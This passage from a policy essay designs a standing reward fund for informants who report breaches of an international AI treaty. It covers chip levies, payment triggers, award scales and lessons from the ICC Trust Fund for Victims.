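Real informants would also be in danger. A government could pose as a foreign buyer, offer an award and arrest whoever replied. An engineer would have no safe way to tell a genuine offer from a trap. A single channel run by the treaty body, with a published address and an office that people can visit, would be much harder to imitate.

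### One great power as enforcer

Extinction Bounties suggests that, without a full treaty, one great power could impose its bounty scheme on the world. The United States could apply its AI rules to anyone who operates there or does business with its citizens, and violators would pay enormous fines to whoever reported them, wherever the offence took place. The site compares this with American laws on foreign bribery, financial crime and export controls.

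An American law could pay rewards out of fines on violators, but a rival state's courts would still be judging foreign companies. American courts could reach a foreign company with customers or bank accounts in the United States. They could not collect from a military laboratory, and nobody outside the United States could use the system to punish the American government. China could adopt a similar law and fine American firms. Each country would then protect its own firms, and companies that did business in both would face accusations in both.

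Extinction Bounties calls armed conflict "very unlikely" because the rules would affect only a few thousand top researchers. But the number of researchers is a poor guide to this risk. Governments have gone to great lengths to protect far smaller groups of weapons scientists, and a state that expected superintelligence to decide its future would care more about a few hundred people than about most industries. The argument is stronger for private firms whose governments do not consider them strategically important.

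### Making rival money safer

The most important safeguard is to have someone other than the funder judge the report. If an independent panel relies on physical evidence and accepts only 2 per cent of false claims, the fabricator in the earlier example loses money, whoever funded the award. A rival's money would then do little harm, as long as the rival could not take it back or influence appointments to the panel.

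A gift without earmarks is also safer than an offer to pay for reports about one country. If the United States gave to a shared pool, for example, its money could reward someone for exposing a breach by an American laboratory. A state that planned to obey the agreement would lose little by giving on these terms, though it might still refuse out of pride or fear of false accusations. It would have less reason to give than if it could choose the target, so the pool might be smaller.

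Funders should not know about open cases, because a state that knew of a report against its rival could offer money to encourage the panel. The agreement would therefore have to restrict the treaty body's duty to share everything with the United States and China. Alternatively, the treaty body could accept gifts during only one month each year and use them only for reports that arrive after that month.

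Requiring rival states to match each other's gifts would make the pool look fair, but the smaller offer would determine its size. If the United States offered $20 million and China only $5 million, strict matching would produce $10 million, less than one full award. A state could keep the pool empty by giving nothing. Limiting each donor's share of the total would protect fairness nearly as well if many states gave, but with only two donors it has the same weakness as matching.

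No rule would stop intelligence agencies from paying informants secretly. The agreement could require informants to declare any such payment, and its administrators could deduct it from the award and treat the report as a lead that inspectors must check. A complete ban on evidence from paid sources would be a mistake, because in Case C a rival's informant might be the only source.

### Donors without a stake

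Private donors already help people who report problems at AI companies, but with services and expenses rather than awards. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* lists three organisations as of November 2025, none of which promises a payment for a successful report. LASST pays legal costs in AI safety cases, but handles legal issues only in the United States. Psst.org and The Signals Network work globally and can also help with living expenses, security, mental health care and a change of career.

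These grants could still reduce the award that an informant needs. AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000. By the earlier formula, a $200,000 grant would reduce the necessary award by about $230,000 under the prompt scheme and $490,000 under the slow one. The grant would cover only a small part of the $10 million loss, but it would arrive when the informant needed it most. The funds support only reports based on legally obtained information, which might exclude an engineer who revealed a classified project.

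A foundation could give an AI treaty body the whole $23 million reserve and have no stake in the verdict, since it would have no laboratory to protect and no reason to want one country found guilty. The treaty body should still check where the donor's wealth comes from, because a donor whose fortune is mostly in one AI company's shares would gain from a ruling against a competitor, just as the company would.

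## A standing reward fund that draws on several sources

A standing reward fund is money set aside before any report arrives and usable only for awards. It can draw on a foundation's gift, a levy on chips and a government's contribution, which arrive on different dates and are unlikely to coincide with the day an informant's report proves true. Because the fund already holds money, the informant need not wait for a fine.

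A budget line cannot do this reliably, because governments reapprove it each year and usually take back unspent money. A violator-funded pool that follows the SEC's rule cannot do it either, no matter how large its balance, because it owes informants nothing until the violator they reported pays.

### Six rules for the fund

The amounts in these rules are illustrative.

1. **Opening capital.** The agreement takes effect only once the fund holds $25 million, from states or from a donor with no stake in the outcome. That covers two awards of $11.4 million and leaves $2.2 million.
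2. **Yearly income.** A levy on registered chips raises $3 million a year. With 10 million chips on the registers, the owners pay 30 cents for each.
3. **Target reserve.** The fund aims to hold two full awards, or $22.8 million. If it holds less than one, states must restore it to the target within three months. If it holds more than four, the levy stops until the balance falls.
4. **Payment trigger.** An award falls due when an independent panel certifies that the informant's report is true. It does not depend on a fine, a conviction or a vote of the Executive Council.
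5. **Recovery.** The violator owes the fund whatever the fund paid the informant, who does not have to wait for this money.
6. **Protection of the balance.** The fund may not lend to the treaty body, pay its staff or return money to governments while the agreement lasts.

### When an award should fall due

The payment trigger matters more than the size of the fund. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that inspectors confirm 60 per cent of true reports, the state then imposes a penalty 60 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of penalised violators pay. The table shows the reward an informant with $10 million to lose would need under three possible triggers, assuming waits of six months, two years and four years.

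| The award falls due when | Chance that a true report earns an award | Award needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors confirm the report | 60 per cent | $17.1 million |
| The state imposes a penalty | 36 per cent | $30.6 million |
| The violator pays the penalty | 25 per cent | $48.2 million |

Because the fund pays when a report is confirmed, it can offer about a third as much and still give the informant the same incentive to report. The $11.4 million award is based on the assumption that inspectors do better than this and confirm nearly all true reports.

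Ontario's securities regulator can pay some awards even if the violator never pays its penalty. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) sets awards at 5 to 15 per cent of the penalties it orders, up to C$5 million, and says that only awards above C$1.5 million depend on whether the violator pays. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, describes the policy as largely modelled on the SEC's, so the departure from the SEC's approach was probably deliberate. Informants in Ontario must still wait until all appeals are over, and a report that leads to no penalty earns nothing.

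The main objection to paying on confirmation is that a panel that decides within months knows less than a court does after a trial, so it will make more mistakes. Beri and Baker explain that if false reports succeed often enough, firms expect punishment whether or not they comply, and so have less reason to comply. Under the fund's rules, though, an award would cost the accused firm nothing directly, although news of it might lower the firm's share price. The fund would charge the firm only after a full hearing, and would bear the loss if the hearing cleared it. In the earlier example in which one confirmed report in seven was false, these losses would average about $1.6 million for each award paid.

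The fund could also hold back half of each award for a year while inspectors finished their work. At 5 per cent interest, compensating for the delay would raise the necessary award only from $11.4 million to about $11.7 million, a small cost for an extra year to discover a forgery.

### A published scale in place of a percentage

A percentage of the penalty pays more for reports of larger breaches. A single fixed award would lose that link. Beri and Baker cite an economic model by Givati in which the best reward rises with both the violator's expected gain and the informant's personal cost. A treaty could respect both by publishing a scale, with ceilings that depend on the size of the breach and awards below them that depend on the informant's recent pay. An illustrative scale might look like this:

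| Confirmed breach | Highest award | Value of the hidden chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 17 to 1,000 H100s | $250,000 | $0.5 million to $31 million |
| Cluster of 1,001 to 10,000 H100s | $4 million | $31 million to $310 million |
| Larger cluster, or any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | $11.4 million | More than $310 million for the cluster |

Each ceiling is below the value of the smallest cluster in its row, so two partners who hid a cluster in order to report it would lose more than they gained if inspectors took the chips. The bands depend on the number of chips, not on how long the violator has used them. An informant who knew a cluster was about to grow into a higher band might still wait to report it, so the panel should count chips the violator plans to add.

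Setting awards for illegal training runs is harder. At the speed Scher and colleagues estimate, 1,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 11 days. If the chips last four years, 11 days of use is worth only about $230,000. Two partners could stage such a run on rented chips and share $11.4 million, unless the one who took the blame faced prison or lost a deposit larger than the award. A fund that pays the full award for illegal runs therefore needs a deposit of at least that size on every cluster that could carry one out.

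Somebody also has to update the scale as salaries change. If the Council had to do it, either government could block an update and let the awards lose value. Linking the scale to an index of AI salaries would avoid the need for a vote.

### Ten years of the fund's accounts

The ledger below, in millions of dollars, covers a decade with three awards. If one valid claim arrived every five years on average, a typical decade would bring two awards, and about a third of decades would bring three or more. The ledger leaves out interest on the balance and extra payments from states.

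| Year | Levy | Recovery | Award | Balance at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | – | – | – | 25.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | – | – | 28.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | – | 11.4 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | – | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | – | – | 14.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | – | – | 17.2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 12.6 | – | 32.8 |
| 7 | 3.0 | – | 11.4 | 24.4 |
| 8 | 3.0 | – | – | 27.4 |
| 9 | 3.0 | – | – | 30.4 |
| 10 | 3.0 | – | – | 33.4 |

The fund is weakest at the end of year 3, when it is $200,000 short of the amount needed to pay another award. The $12.6 million in year 6 comes from the first violator, who repays the award with about four years' interest at 2.5 per cent. If that money never arrived, the fund could still pay the informant in year 7 and would end the decade with $20.8 million.

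Without opening capital, the fund would have only $6 million in year 2 and could not pay the first award. If informants waited in a queue, the first would be paid two years late, the second three years late and the third one year late. A violator-funded pool would do worse, because it would receive nothing until year 6. It could then pay the first informant and have $1.2 million left for the other two.

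The timing of claims would vary from decade to decade. With the same capital, levy and average rate of claims, the fund could pay every award on time in about 93 per cent of decades, even if it never recovered any money. If claims came twice as often, that share would fall to 59 per cent. Raising the levy to 60 cents a chip would help, but only once the extra money had built up.

### A fund that separates the judges from the money

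The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, already divides the work this way. Its judges order convicted people to pay reparations to their victims. A separate body, the Trust Fund for Victims, holds money from other sources and can pay when the convicted person cannot.

Under the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Regulations of the Trust Fund for Victims* (2005), the fund's board members are unpaid and serve in a personal capacity. They try to reach consensus but can decide by majority, so no member has a veto. The court's regular budget covers the board's expenses. The fund keeps its accounts separate from the court's and raises most of its programme money without the court's involvement, according to the legal non-profit PILPG and the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, so a conviction does not help the judges pay their staff.

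The separation is incomplete because judges approve the board's plan for carrying out each order, and the court's member states elect the board. In December 2024 the member states elected board members from Bangladesh, Brazil, Estonia, Ireland and Sierra Leone (Trust Fund for Victims, 2025). An AI award fund could likewise choose its managers from countries that have no leading AI laboratory.

The board's power to help victims before the court has convicted anyone is a useful precedent for paying rewards before a verdict. The board must first notify the judges, who have 45 days to object that the help would prejudge the case or violate the presumption of innocence. If they need more time, the board waits another 30 days, or longer if it agrees to, and can then go ahead. An AI panel could give the Executive Council similar notice of an award. If an objection required both members' votes, the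 accused government could not block payment on its own, and payment could go ahead if neither member responded.

However, the board's discretion is a poor model for informant rewards. The board decides whether to cover what a convicted person cannot pay, so victims have no firm claim on the fund's own money. An informant should have a right to the award once the panel has certified the report.

### Why gifts are not enough

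The ICC's fund separates decisions from funding well, but it is underfunded. Its regulations bar it from funding programmes with member states' compulsory contributions, so it depends mainly on donations. It received about €5.7 million from 29 states in 2024, but less than €500,000 from eight states in the first half of 2025.

Mwende (2026), in *Financial woes threaten victims' hopes for ICC reparations*, puts the total of the ICC's six reparations orders at about €171 million and contributions to the fund since 2004 at €53 million. The six orders she lists add up to about €99 million, but that is still nearly twice what the fund has received, and the fund has other programmes to pay for. The largest order is for €52.4 million. The court made it in February 2024 against Dominic Ongwen, a former commander of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, for an estimated 49,772 victims, according to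 ICC (2024). By April 2025, no state had contributed to it.

The regulations require the board to manage its money with pending cases in mind, but they set no minimum reserve. The court's auditor also found that the fund's plan for 2023 to 2025 had no specific fundraising targets. An AI award fund would face the same risk without a compulsory levy and a reserve that someone was required to refill.

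The Trust Fund for Victims' 2005 regulations banned earmarks on government gifts, but in 2007 member states allowed them for money that the board or its executive director had requested, according to the fund's *Legal basis*. Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands then paid the whole $1 million order against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Earmarked gifts also paid much of the €2.7 million order over the destruction of mausoleums in Timbuktu. These were the two smallest orders, so donors may have picked what they could afford. Donors to an AI fund would be more likely to pick cases against their rivals, so its ban on earmarked government gifts should have no exceptions.

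### Recovering an award from the violator

Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) must make every reparations order against the convicted person, even if the court's trust fund is to carry it out, according to the court's summary of the Ongwen judgment, ICC (2024). The offender therefore still owes the debt. Under an AI agreement, the reward fund could likewise pay the informant and take over the claim against the violator.

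The ICC has recovered very little from perpetrators. In two decades, its fund received money from them in only one case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ICC awards $8.4 million in reparations to victims of al Qaeda-linked leader* (2026). Most of those convicted had no assets, and Mwende points out that the court cannot seize property without help from states. Judges told officials to keep checking the finances of Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese militia leader, but this has produced no concrete result so far.

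A large AI developer would be much more able to pay than a militia commander. But a treaty body would still depend on states to collect the money unless it already held a deposit from the firm or could claim on an insurer. The fund should therefore set its levy as if it would recover nothing.

The fund should recover only the award, interest and the cost of investigating the report, so that its managers do not profit from guilty verdicts.

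### Money that a government can freeze

Even if the fund were barred from returning money to governments, a powerful government could still cut off the fund's access to its accounts. On 9 October 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC as a whole, after previously targeting individual officials. According to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to shield Americans from investigation and prosecution.

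US sanctions cut the International Criminal Court off from American banks and the use of dollars, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. American companies have until about April 2027 to end their dealings with the court. Japan, its largest contributor, paid early, and diplomats have discussed asking the European Central Bank to handle the court's money. A Trust Fund project that provides medical care to victims fell more than a year behind after a partner organisation withdrew because of the sanctions.

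The United States is not a member of the ICC, but it would be a founder and one of two main contributors under the MIRI draft. An American government accused of running a secret laboratory could use the same powers against an award fund, and China could try something similar through its own banks. Spreading the money among several countries and currencies, as with deposits, would limit the damage. If the fund split its $25 million equally among three countries, a freeze by one government would leave $16.7 million, enough for one award. At the low point in year 3, a freeze would leave only $7.5 million, which is another reason to refill the fund quickly.

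### Who pays first, and who pays in the end

The fund's sources would come into play in a fixed order:

1. The fund pays the informant as soon as the panel certifies the report.
2. The fund recovers the award from the violator's deposit or insurer, or through the courts of a state that will cooperate.
3. States refill the fund if its balance is below one full award.
4. Rival states may give money at any time, but only to the general balance and without earmarks. The fund never asks them to pay for a particular report.

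In the ledger, the $11.2 million left in year 3 would trigger a call on states for $11.6 million. If states paid only 76.7 per cent by the deadline, as UN members did in 2025, the fund would have $20.1 million. Late payments would delay the refill, but the fund could still pay the next informant's award on time.

| Case | Does the fund pay the informant? | Who bears the cost in the end? |
|---|---|---|
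| A. Solvent firm, fined by its own state | Yes | The firm |
| B. Firm that cannot pay | Yes | The cloud company's deposit, if there is one; otherwise the levy payers |
| C. Government laboratory or protected firm | If the panel can get evidence | The guilty state's deposit, if there is one; otherwise the levy payers |
| D. Breach prevented | If documents or chips prove the plan | The firm's deposit, if plans count as breaches; otherwise the levy payers |
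| E. State outside the agreement | If outside evidence is strong enough | The levy payers |

Case A is the only one in which the violator can normally be expected to repay the award, but that repayment would be enough to keep the fund solvent for some time. Suppose one claim of each kind arrived over ten years, one every second year, beginning with Case A. The awards would cost $57 million, and opening capital and levies would provide $55 million. If the firm in Case A repaid $12.6 million in year 6, the fund could pay all five informants and have $10.6 million left. Without that repayment, the fund would be $2 million short when it had to pay the fifth award, and states would have to make up the difference.

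### Where the fund would still fail

Like any reserve, the fund cannot pay for a report that the panel cannot confirm, even if the report is true. An accused government could therefore still block an award by keeping inspectors out, unless the panel had enough evidence from elsewhere.

The United States and China might also refuse to sign an agreement under which a panel could confirm a breach over their veto. The Council would then have to confirm breaches itself, and a deadlock would stop the award. The drafters could treat a split vote as confirmation for the award, but then a single vote would release the money, and each government could use the fund to pay its own agents for stories about the other.

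A smaller payment might avoid this problem. The panel could judge a report credible without establishing that it is true, and the fund could then pay the informant's legal bills and rent directly. At an illustrative $500,000 a year for four years, these payments would cover a fifth of a $10 million loss, which would not persuade most researchers to give up their careers.

A deadlock would also make the violator unlikely to repay the award, because the Council would not have recognised the breach. The levy would then have to cover the whole award.

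Even a certified award may not reach the informant, because a government could arrest them, learn of the payment and take it. The ICC's fund has to check that victims have received their money, and its regulations recommend spot checks against fraud. An AI fund would need to do more, for example by holding the award in trust abroad until the informant was free to collect it, or by paying it to family members who had already left the country.
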